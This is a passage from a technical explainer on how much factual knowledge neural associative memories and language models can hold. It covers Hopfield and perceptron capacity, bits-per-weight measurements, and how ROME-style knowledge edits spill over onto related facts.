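Between Hopfield's rule and the best possible weights is the pseudo-inverse rule, which cancels the overlaps directly. Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*, gives the weight between neurons i and j as

w_ij = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_q ξ_i^p (C⁻¹)_pq ξ_j^q

where ξ_i^p is the state of neuron i in pattern p, and C is the table of overlaps between all the patterns. If the patterns don't overlap, C⁻¹ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula reduces to Hopfield's.

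The same correction gives exact recall for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Their keys overlap by 0.8, so C⁻¹ has 2.78 on the diagonal and −2.22 elsewhere. Looking up the Eiffel Tower then returns "Paris" with a strength of 2.78 × 1 − 2.22 × 0.8 = 1 and "Rome" with a strength of −2.22 × 1 + 2.78 × 0.8 = 0, so the crosstalk is gone. But as the keys become more similar, the entries of C⁻¹ grow in magnitude, and a small error in the key changes the result more.

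The inverse exists only if the patterns are linearly independent, so N neurons can store at most N of them. *Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987) shows that recall is perfect up to that limit. But in its simulations of up to 400 neurons, the amount of damage the network could repair fell to zero as the number of patterns approached the number of neurons.

| Weights | Limit for N inputs | Standard of recall |
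|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's rule | about 0.14N | About 1.5% of neurons may be wrong |
| Pseudo-inverse rule | N | No errors, but almost no damage can be repaired near the limit |
| Best weights, no margin | 2N | Every neuron has the right sign, but may be only just on the right side |
| Best weights, κ = 1 | 0.52N | Every neuron has the right sign by a margin of 1 |

The pseudo-inverse rule has a capacity of at most N because it makes each total equal an exact number. This gives n equations with N unknowns, which in general have no solution if n is larger than N. The best weights reach 2N because each total only needs the right sign, which is easier to achieve. Bollé, Kühn and van Mourik (1993), in *Optimal capacity of graded-response perceptrons*, calculated the capacity for requirements between these two, using a neuron whose output can be any number from −1 to 1. When they spread the required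 outputs evenly over this range and gave the neuron the best sensitivity, its capacity was N for exact outputs and rose steadily as they allowed larger errors.

Whether a memory is full depends on the rule that set its weights and on how accurate recall must be. Hopfield's rule fails when the memory holds about 7% of what the best weights could store. Heavy crosstalk is therefore weak evidence that a memory has run out of capacity.

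### When similar patterns need different answers

All these limits except the pseudo-inverse rule's assume that the patterns are unrelated. Stojnic (2026) notes in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* that correlated data remain difficult to analyse even for Hopfield's rule. With the best weights, correlations can raise or lower the capacity.

Gardner (1987) considered patterns that share a bias, such as patterns that each have about 90% of the neurons on. The stronger the bias, the more patterns the best weights can store. A neuron that should nearly always be on is usually right if it simply stays on, so its weights mainly have to handle the exceptions. Hopfield's rule doesn't benefit from the bias, and according to Tyulmankov, it can store only a fixed number of biased patterns, however many neurons the network has.

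López, Schröder and Opper (1995), in *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron*, found the opposite effect. They arranged the patterns in pairs, with no relation between different pairs. Let R be the overlap between the two patterns of a pair if both need the same answer, and minus the overlap if they need opposite answers. With no margin, the capacity is then given by

1/α_c = 1/4 + arccos(R)/(2π)

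| The two patterns in each pair | R | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, same answer | 1 | 4N |
| Similar, same answer | 0.8 | 2.84N |
| Unrelated | 0 | 2N |
| Similar, opposite answers | −0.8 | 1.54N |
| Almost identical, opposite answers | close to −1 | 1.33N |

Suppose a neuron should output yes for people born in Paris, and it has to distinguish two French film directors of the same generation, one born in Paris and the other in Lyon. Their keys probably overlap strongly, because so much else about them is the same. The weights must therefore make the output depend on the small difference between the keys and hardly at all on what they share. If both directors were born in Paris, storing that fact for one would almost store it for the other.

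The figure of 1.33N comes from counting dimensions. Ignoring what two nearly identical patterns share uses up one dimension per pair, so n/2 pairs leave N − n/2 dimensions. In that space, each pair acts as a single random pattern, and Cover's result allows two per dimension. Setting n/2 = 2(N − n/2) gives n = 4N/3. Larger groups of conflicting patterns can push the limit closer to N, but not below it, because Cover's count allows any answers for up to N linearly independent patterns.

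Similarity alone doesn't change the capacity. When López and colleagues assigned the answers at random, the easy and difficult pairs balanced out and the limit was again exactly 2N. Facts about the world include both kinds of pair. People with similar keys often speak the same language, but their birthplaces and birthdays may have little to do with what else they share. We can't tell from the perceptron results which effect is stronger in a language model.

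### From one neuron to a whole layer

A language model has to pick one answer from many, using a whole matrix of weights. Two papers from 2026 determined the capacity for this task. In both, a d × d matrix stores n random key-value pairs, and a fact counts as recalled if its own value scores higher than all the others.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large matrices, the limit is

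d² = 2n ln n

where ln is the natural logarithm. If d² is larger than this by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly recalls every fact, and if it is smaller by any fixed percentage, almost certainly none does. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, arrived at the same limit by applying Gardner's method to a simplified version of the problem, in which each key has its own set of competing answers.

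The formula comes from comparing the right answer's score with the largest wrong one. The right answer scores about 1. Crosstalk gives each wrong answer a random score with a typical size of √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times as big. The right answer therefore scores highest if √(2n ln n)/d is less than 1.

For d = 1,024, the limit is about 49,000 facts, or 47 per dimension. This is more than one pair per dimension because that lower limit applies to recall without crosstalk, whereas here the right answer only has to score highest. The formula becomes accurate slowly as matrices grow, and the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more than it predicts.

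A plain sum of outer products needs d² to be about 8n ln n, four times as much, so it could hold only about 14,000 facts at this size. Giorlandino and colleagues traced the difference to the scores of the right answers. With outer products, these scores vary widely from fact to fact, and the lowest fall below the score of a wrong answer. The best matrix raises each right answer's score just above that of the strongest wrong answer, with little variation. To prove that the limit is achievable, Barnfield and colleagues stored all the facts as outer products in most of the dimensions, then used a small reserved block of dimensions to repair only the few facts with weak margins.

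Capacity rises further if the right answer only has to beat the average score of the strongest tenth of its competitors, which guarantees it a place in roughly the top tenth. The layer can then store up to about 0.25d² facts, or 258,000 for d = 1,024, with nearly all of them meeting this standard. Barnfield and colleagues' formula for this limit is equivalent to Gardner's, with d² weights in place of N and a margin of 1.75, which is the average score of the strongest tenth when wrong answers have a typical score of 1. The top tenth would contain about 25,800 candidates, too many to be useful as an answer, but later layers could narrow them down.

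Both papers assume random keys. Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't change if the keys vary more in some directions than in others, because the matrix can rescale those directions. This covers overlap caused by uneven variation across all the keys, but not the case of the two directors, where two particular keys are close to each other.

### Suitable weights may exist without an edit finding them

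These capacities concern whether suitable weights exist, not how to find them. For a perceptron, a simple procedure goes through the patterns repeatedly and, whenever an answer is wrong, adds the pattern to the weights or subtracts it. Cover cites a theorem that this finds suitable weights in a finite number of steps if there are any. The task is much harder if each weight can only be 1 or −1, and in 1989 Mézard still described the capacity in that case as unknown.

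An edit changes weights that already store many facts in order to add one more. Suppose a large perceptron stores 1.5N random patterns and we want to add another. By Cover's count, weights that satisfy all the old patterns and the new one almost certainly exist, whichever answer the new one needs. But the current weights have an even chance of getting the new pattern wrong. If we correct them by adding or subtracting the new pattern, the weighted sum for every old pattern shifts in proportion to its overlap with the new one, and any that were barely classified correctly may flip. The perceptron procedure would go back and repair them. An edit that uses only the new fact cannot, so it can damage old facts even when the memory has room for all of them.

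Near the storage limit, where q is close to 1, the weight settings that still work all lie close together, so even a small change in almost any direction breaks some stored pattern. An edit can protect old facts by including them as constraints, but each constraint leaves less freedom to store the new fact.

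## How much factual knowledge a language model can hold

The limits described so far apply to a single layer of weights with random keys. A transformer has many layers, and gradient descent shapes its keys as well as its values but may not find the best weights. Despite these differences, the classical result that the number of facts a model can hold grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights still applies. In several experiments, the capacity was about two bits of factual knowledge per weight.

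### From one matrix to a transformer

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d matrix built as a plain sum of outer products of random keys and values can recall about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. A fact counts as recalled if the right answer scores highest, as in the later and more exact result of Barnfield and colleagues. The proof requires every fact to have a different value. If many facts share a value, the capacity can be as low as d because, as in the Louvre example, crosstalk from keys with the same value all points in one direction and doesn't cancel.

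An MLP with m neurons can store about md facts. Its first matrix and nonlinear step turn a vector of d numbers into m activations, which serve as the key for the second matrix. Random keys of m numbers overlap by about 1/√m. With n stored facts, crosstalk gives a wrong answer a typical score of √(n/(md)), compared with √(n/d²) for the d × d matrix, so md replaces d². The nonlinear step is essential because without it the m activations would be mixtures of the same d inputs, and the keys would have only d independent directions.

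Nichani and colleagues tested both results by training memories of different sizes and finding the most items each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. To store n items, d² had to grow in proportion to n log n for the matrix, and md had to grow at the same rate for the MLP.

They then gave a one-layer transformer a harder task, in which a subject and a relation appear at random places among irrelevant tokens and the model has to produce the answer. They proved that either the attention weights or the MLP weights can store all the facts if there are enough of those weights. In experiments, the number of facts the model could store grew linearly with its total number of weights for many model shapes. With 1,024 facts, accuracy stayed near 100% when they made the MLP smaller and the attention block larger, so attention also contributes to a transformer's capacity.

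No arrangement of weights can do much better. A fact with M equally likely answers contains log₂ M bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. To get n such facts right, a model needs at least n log₂ M bits. If it has fewer, it does best by storing the most common facts. Nichani and colleagues showed that when the frequency of the x-th most common fact falls as x^(−α), the average loss of a model with B bits can't fall faster than B^(1−α). For α = 2, doubling the model's size therefore halves the loss at best. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti studied the same relation earlier in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2024).

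### Memories built by hand

The 2024 proof guarantees far less than trained models achieve. For F facts, its guarantee for MLPs may fall short of the optimum by a factor of (log F)¹¹, which is in the trillions for a million facts. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, narrowed this gap by calculating the weights in two stages. An encoder turns each key into a short code, and a linear decoder expands the code into a vector that scores highest for the right answer. This construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the earlier one.

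*MLPs are Hebbians* later introduced a simpler design that stores F facts in about F log F weights. That is the best possible growth rate, since each fact carries about log F bits. But to store the same number of facts, even the best version needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as an MLP trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent evidently finds efficient weights, although nobody has fully explained how.

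The constructions also show that crowding reduces capacity. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, the number of weights needed grows with the square of how crowded the keys are, so keys twice as crowded as random ones need four times as many weights. Crowded values have the same effect. Dugan and colleagues rescaled some very unevenly spread values, which reduced the number of weights needed by a factor of up to 32.

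The margin by which the right answer outscores the others also matters, as it did for Gardner's perceptron. *MLPs are Hebbians* reports that a transformer could reliably use a finished memory put into it only if every right answer scored highest by a clear margin, because attention delivered a slightly different key each time.

### Measuring bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These six attributes contain 47.6 bits of information per person. The dataset also gave a city of work, but this added no information because the employer determined it. Most of the text came from randomly chosen sentence templates.

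They used the probabilities a model gave to the right answers to measure how much of this information it had stored. A birth city is one of 200, so it carries 7.6 bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has stored 6.6. Adding up the stored bits for everyone and dividing by the number of weights gives the model's bits per weight.

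GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the best stored about 1 bit per weight. Depth and width made little difference, and with 1,000 presentations, neither did removing every MLP layer. The models could also answer questions about nearly all of the facts they had stored, so they had not just memorised sentences word for word.

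In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token was drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. They increased the number of strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising, at around 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the added precision did not increase capacity.

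Morris and colleagues state that the lower figure of 2 came from quantisation, which means storing weights with fewer bits. It actually came from the probabilities, and quantisation was a separate test. The two experiments differ in several other ways:

- Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn sentence patterns. Every token counted in the random strings.
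- A biography has to be retrievable from a name in varying sentences. A random string always continues in the same way.
- The models trained on random strings had far more practice. They processed about 2 billion strings, so a model with 100,000 different strings saw each one about 20,000 times.

The amount of training is probably not the main reason for the gap. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer models on random facts for up to 40,000 presentations each and searched for the smallest model that got every fact right. In the six largest datasets, these models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight. Requiring every fact to be right is a stricter standard than that of Morris and colleagues, who also counted partly learned strings. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so the reason for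 the gap is still unknown.

Basareh and colleagues emphasise that the width their models needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which at first seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per weight. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19 was enough, with 4,617 weights in the attention and MLP blocks. But those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of these weights, far more than a 16- or 32-bit number can hold.

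Most of the information was in the embedding table, which holds the starting vector for every token. Every person or place in these experiments was a token with its own row, so the table grew with the data and made up 99% of the weights. When Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, the width needed rose from 6 to 45. The sizes they report imply 2.2 bits per weight with the large table and 1.8 with the small one. The facts had largely moved from the table to the layers, and the model stored nearly as many bits per weight.

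The same experiments show that poor training can easily be mistaken for limited capacity. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights needed in the blocks grew faster than the number of facts. Measured capacity is therefore only a lower limit on what the architecture can hold.

### An estimate for a model with 8 billion weights

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. The number of facts that fit depends on how many possible answers each fact has. A founding year within a 500-year range takes about 9 bits, and one person or place out of a million takes about 20.

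| Conditions | Bits per weight | Total bits | Facts of 10 bits | Facts of 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, after reducing weights to 4 bits | 0.7 | 5.6 billion | 560 million | 280 million |
| Biographies, 100 presentations | 1 | 8 billion | 800 million | 400 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 16 billion | 1.6 billion | 800 million |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 29 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.4 billion |

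A reasonable guess is that a language model could hold several hundred million to a few billion simple facts, or the six attributes of about 340 million invented people. Facts that a model can partly guess take up less capacity. For example, someone born in Paris probably speaks French. But a real model also needs weights for grammar, reasoning and programming, so it presumably holds fewer facts than this.

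Comparisons with reference works are much less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This estimate relies on their belief that 20.5 billion words of such text contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. A 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which Basareh and colleagues discuss, estimated that memorising the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights. Lu and colleagues presented each fact at most 200 times in their scaling experiments, which probably explains part of the difference.

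### Are deployed models near the limit?

Modern models are trained on more information than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carried only a tenth of a bit of new information, the training data would contain 1.5 trillion bits, at least 50 times what the model could hold.

A language model's weights are not necessarily full of facts. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, the models memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting new text. More training may therefore change what the weights store as well as how much.

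Rare facts may also be missing because the model saw them too few times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk text about people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared in training. The junk made up seven eighths of the training data. With 100 presentations of each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the junk. With 1,000 presentations amid the junk, it stored only 1.3 times less than it had with 100 presentations and no junk. Limited space can't explain most of the initial loss, since the same models stored far more of the facts after more presentations.

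In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure subjects such as little-known researchers. Across 93 models with published weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although models have become much better at reasoning for their size. This is indirect evidence that the older models did not have much spare room, because better training should otherwise have allowed newer ones to store more rare facts.

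That would suggest a capacity limit, but the argument has two weaknesses. If obscure facts are still rare in newer training data, newer models are trained on them only slightly more than older models were. Li also removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which makes a close relationship with model size more likely.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on their recall of scholarly references and found that recall varied with how often a topic appears in the training data as well as with model size. Together, the two factors explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74% to 94% within single families.

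Quantisation could test more directly whether a deployed model is near its limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, when filled to capacity, lost almost no knowledge when their weights were reduced to 8 bits, but reducing the weights to 4 bits lowered the knowledge stored from 2 bits per weight to 0.7. If a deployed model kept all its rare facts at 4 bits, using the same method, it would probably be well below its limit. Many models remain useful even when compressed to under 2 bits per weight, but that is weak evidence that they kept their rare facts, which may be lost first.

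The evidence doesn't settle whether deployed models are close to their capacity limit. Too little exposure to rare facts during training would explain the evidence at least as well as limited capacity would.

### Superposition

A count of bits says nothing about how a model arranges its knowledge. The best-known account of that arrangement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One of their small networks had to compress five inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct all five:

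x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one input. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b adds an adjustable offset to each output. Some inputs mattered more than others for the network's score.

When all five inputs were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones as directions at right angles and ignored the other three. When each input was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four inputs as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a regular pentagon.

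In the pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If only one input is active, ReLU removes the negative contributions, and a slightly negative offset can remove the 0.31. If two inputs are active, their contributions mix and cause errors. Overlapping directions therefore help only if inputs are rarely active together. Without ReLU, the network could not remove the interference and did not use superposition.

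Facts seem well suited to this, since answering a typical question requires only a few of the millions that a model stores. But the toy networks represented independent inputs, not facts about people who have much in common.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found a form of superposition in small transformers that had learned facts. Each subject's embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of the subject's attributes, and the MLP selected the attribute needed to answer the question. To check this, they froze a trained MLP and calculated embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. The MLP then answered many questions about those facts correctly, without further training.

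Ravfogel and colleagues note that this arrangement needs about as many weights in total as storing the facts in the layers. But it affects the kind of mistake an undersized model makes. In their undersized models, 78% to 84% of the errors, compared with 0.37% expected by chance, gave another attribute of the right subject, such as the city where someone works instead of the city where they were born.

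Existing language models share some structure with the small transformers. They split most names into several tokens, so they can't keep one embedding per person. But Ravfogel and colleagues could often read a subject's attributes from the residual stream with a simple linear map, most accurately between 50% and 80% of the way through the layers. This shows that the information is present in a simple form, but it doesn't show that the model uses it the way the small transformers do.

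### Two ways for a memory to be full

A memory is *out of bits* when no setting of its weights would let it hold more information. It is *out of directions* when it has at least as many keys as dimensions, so a new key has to overlap with old ones. These two limits can differ enormously.

Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and the layer's second matrix turns their activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers. This matrix has about 59 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold almost 6 million facts of 20 bits. But at most 14,336 keys for the matrix can be orthogonal, so if each fact needed a key orthogonal to all the others, the matrix could store less than 1% of those facts.

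An efficient memory needs overlapping keys, because orthogonal keys would limit a d × d matrix to d facts instead of about d². The same applies to MLPs. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) used orthogonal embeddings to simplify their analysis in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, but note that overlapping ones would need fewer weights. A model whose keys overlap may therefore still have unused capacity.

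Keys can also overlap when plenty of directions are unused. Training tends to give similar subjects similar keys, as with the two film directors of the same generation. Erasing thousands of unrelated facts would free up bits but wouldn't move the directors' keys apart, so an edit to one director's birthplace could still change the answer for the other.

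## How one edited fact changes the answers for others

We can calculate exactly how much an edit made with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the edited matrix's output for any other key. Predicting whether that change also alters the model's answer is harder, because later layers process the edited layer's output.

### A ROME edit step by step

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The procedure that Meng and colleagues designed has four steps.

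1. **Choose a layer.** ROME changes the second matrix of a single MLP block. In GPT-2 XL this is layer 18 of 48, in the middle of the range where causal tracing found the largest effect of MLPs. Test edits at other layers and tokens confirmed that edits survive rewording best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.
2. **Compute the key.** The model reads texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", and ROME records the neuron activations at the last token. These depend slightly on the preceding words, so ROME averages them over a set of short random openings. Without the openings, the combined score for success, generalisation and locality fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
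3. **Find the new value.** Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search, which takes at most 20 rounds.
4. **Write the pair.** ROME adds one outer product to the matrix, chosen so that the key now returns the new value.

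The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. After this edit, the model generated text placing the Eiffel Tower right across from St. Peter's Basilica.

### How far an edit moves other keys

The fourth step determines the spillover within the edited layer. Let W be the old matrix, and let K and V hold all the stored keys and values as columns. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made WK as close to V as possible, in the sense of the smallest total squared error. Such a matrix satisfies

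W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should also fit the old pairs as closely as possible, but it has to return exactly the new value v_e for the edited key k_e. Minimising the squared error under this condition, with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (here a vector), gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k_eᵀ

We now write C for K Kᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second. Because C is symmetric, the result is

(Ŵ − W) C = Λ k_eᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ

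The condition Ŵk_e = v_e then determines Λ:

Λ = (v_e − W k_e) / (k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e)

To see what happens to another key k_j, multiply the change in the matrix by that key:

Ŵ k_j − W k_j = p (v_e − W k_e), where p = k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_j / k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e

The interference coefficient p is the share of the edit's change in value that also reaches the other key. At p = 0 the other key's value doesn't change, and at p = 1 it receives the entire change. A negative p moves the value in the opposite direction, which in our example is away from Rome and towards Paris. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used p to study why repeated editing fails.

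Without C⁻¹, p would be the overlap between two keys of length one, as in the earlier Colosseum example. C⁻¹ adjusts for all the other keys, much as the pseudo-inverse rule did for Hopfield's network. Hu and colleagues describe this adjustment as whitening, which transforms the keys so that they vary equally in every direction. Two keys that overlap strongly before whitening can be orthogonal after it.

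The formula for p holds even if training did not find the best possible W. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) derives the same kind of change for any starting matrix, requiring only that the change install the new value with the smallest average disturbance to other keys. The formula still needs C, and nobody has a list of the keys that a language model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They included every token, even "the" and commas, so in practice a "stored key" is any activation pattern that ordinary text produces.

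Ideally, p would be close to 1 for other ways of naming the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for everything else. But different facts about one subject share a key, as *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) emphasises, so p is 1 between DiCaprio's citizenship and his language for any choice of C.

The best-known successor to ROME is MEMIT. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to edit thousands of facts at once by solving one least-squares problem for all the new pairs. MEMIT also divides the change roughly equally among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that the two methods optimize the same objective, except that ROME requires the exact new value while MEMIT allows a small error to reduce disturbance. For one fact in one layer, allowing this error shrinks the change to the edited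 key and the change to every other key by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still p.

### Three keys in two dimensions

A small example shows when C⁻¹ can prevent spillover. Suppose the matrix stores the Eiffel Tower under the key (1, 0) and Big Ben under (0.6, 0.8). The keys overlap by 0.6. With only these two stored,

C = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and C⁻¹k_e = (1, −0.75)

where a semicolon separates the rows of C. The inner product of (1, −0.75) with Big Ben's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so p = 0. The edit can move the Eiffel Tower to Rome without affecting Big Ben at all, despite the overlap.

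Adding the Brandenburg Gate under the key (0, 1) changes C to [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 1.64] and C⁻¹k_e to (0.82, −0.24). For Big Ben, p is then 0.30/0.82, or about 0.37, and for the Brandenburg Gate it is −0.24/0.82, or about −0.29.

Some spillover is now unavoidable, because Big Ben's key equals 0.6 times the Eiffel Tower's plus 0.8 times the Brandenburg Gate's. A matrix has to return the same mixture of their values. If the Eiffel Tower's value changes, then at least one of the other two has to change as well, and we can only choose how to divide the damage:

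| Change to the matrix | Big Ben moves by | Brandenburg Gate moves by | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the Brandenburg Gate | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Protect Big Ben | 0 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| ROME | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.22 |

ROME finds the division with the smallest sum of squares. It would also produce the second row if C were based only on the Eiffel Tower and Big Ben. The edit would then leave Big Ben unchanged and move the Brandenburg Gate, which C doesn't represent, by more than twice as much as before.

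This can happen in real models too. According to *Moir* (2026), a C estimated from a narrow sample of text leaves the directions used by specialised knowledge unprotected. In experiments on OLMo-2, a long series of ordinary factual edits severely damaged specialised knowledge, whichever form of protection the editing method used.

### How spillover depends on load

The three-key example is a case of a general rule, for which the following derivation is our own. Suppose that a matrix stores n keys of d dimensions, that C includes all of them, and that the edited key is one of them. Let

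h = k_eᵀ C⁻¹ k_e

Square p for every stored key, including the edited one, and add up the results:

Σ p² = k_eᵀ C⁻¹ (Σ k_j k_jᵀ) C⁻¹ k_e / h²

The sum in the brackets is C itself, which cancels one of the two C⁻¹. That leaves h/h², or 1/h. The edited key has p = 1, so the squared coefficients of all the other keys add up to exactly

1/h − 1

To find the average of this over all possible edits, we need the sum of h over all n keys. This sum is the trace of KᵀC⁻¹K, which equals the trace of C⁻¹KKᵀ. Since KKᵀ is C, that is the trace of a d × d identity matrix, which is d. The average h is therefore d/n. The average of several reciprocals is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average, so 1/h averages at least n/d, and the total spillover per edit averages at least

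n/d − 1

In the example, h is 0.82 for the Eiffel Tower, 0.50 for Big Ben and 0.68 for the Brandenburg Gate. These values add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The sums of squares are 0.22, 1.00 and 0.47, respectively, and the table also gives 0.22 for the Eiffel Tower. The three sums average 0.56, slightly above the minimum of 3/2 − 1 = 0.5.

Abdulla and colleagues proved the same minimum for crosstalk in a plain sum of outer products, although here the matrix can have any weights. A better edit to the same matrix can't avoid this minimum either, because ROME's change already has the smallest possible sum of squares. An editor can only accept a weaker edit, change the keys, or move some of the damage to keys that matter less.

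Under the rule, total spillover grows with n mainly because there are more keys to disturb. Dividing the total by the number of other keys gives the average squared coefficient for a single key. If h is the same for all keys, this average is zero at n = d, about 1/(2d) at n = 2d, and 0.9/d at n = 10d. It can't exceed 1/d, so it hardly rises after that. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP layer, so a typical p near that limit would be about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125. Once a memory holds many times more keys than it has dimensions, storing even more makes an edit disturb more facts but barely increases the disturbance to each one.

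Keys in crowded directions have a lower h, so editing their facts causes more spillover. Big Ben's key lies between the other two, and editing its fact moves the Eiffel Tower by 0.6 and the Brandenburg Gate by 0.8. But editing the Eiffel Tower moves Big Ben by only 0.37, so the coefficient for a pair depends on which fact we edit.

### Overlaps in eleven language models

Hu and colleagues measured p in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 with 13 billion weights. They chose 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that every model completed correctly. They recorded each fact's key in every layer, at the last token of the subject's name, and calculated p for all pairs of facts. They did not edit the models for these measurements.

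Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients, most of them close to zero and a few large. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the coefficients were more tightly concentrated around zero in larger models. They were also more concentrated in early layers than in late ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that models have too little capacity to store all facts in fully orthogonal directions, so the directions are only close to orthogonal.

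The measurements don't justify so strong a conclusion. Ordinary text produces far more activation patterns than a layer has dimensions, so some overlap is inevitable. For keys drawn from the same text as C, the average p² is at least 1/d, however the keys are arranged. Finding overlap in every layer therefore confirms that the models are out of directions, in the sense used earlier, but doesn't show whether they are out of bits.

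The same calculation predicts weaker overlap in larger models. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per MLP layer and GPT-J has 16,384, so the minimum for a typical coefficient falls from about 0.018 to 0.008. The additional dimensions could produce much of the trend even if the models store facts equally efficiently.

Hu and colleagues also measured the trend indirectly, using kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close to the average and a few lie very far from it. They interpreted higher kurtosis as weaker overlap, but complete overlaps between a few pairs can raise it too. For example, if 16,242 coefficients follow a normal bell curve with a typical size of 0.02, their kurtosis is 3. Adding 14 coefficients of exactly 1 raises it to about 540, although the total overlap has increased. Hu and colleagues' heatmaps do look cleaner for larger models, so the trend is probably real, but the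 average of p² would have been better evidence for it.

Fourteen is the number of coefficients, two for each of seven pairs, that Hu and colleagues list as 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. Several of the same pairs also had high coefficients in smaller models:

| Subjects | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky, Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.87 and 0.98 | 0.94 and 0.95 | 1.00 |
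| Pierre Trabaud, Patrick Rambaud | 0.90 and 0.97 | 0.96 and 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1, Windows 8.1 | 0.82 and 0.94 | 0.71 and 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov, Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.73 and 0.74 | 0.83 and 0.90 | 1.00 |

Each of the two numbers is the coefficient for editing one of the subjects. Hu and colleagues say the coefficient for Mayakovsky, a poet, and Bukovsky, a dissident, is above 0.95 in the first layer. For most of these models, this is true when editing the fact about at least one of the two men. The researchers warn that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in this layer would change Bukovsky's too. They attribute the high coefficients to the facts being closely related, as both men are native speakers of Russian.

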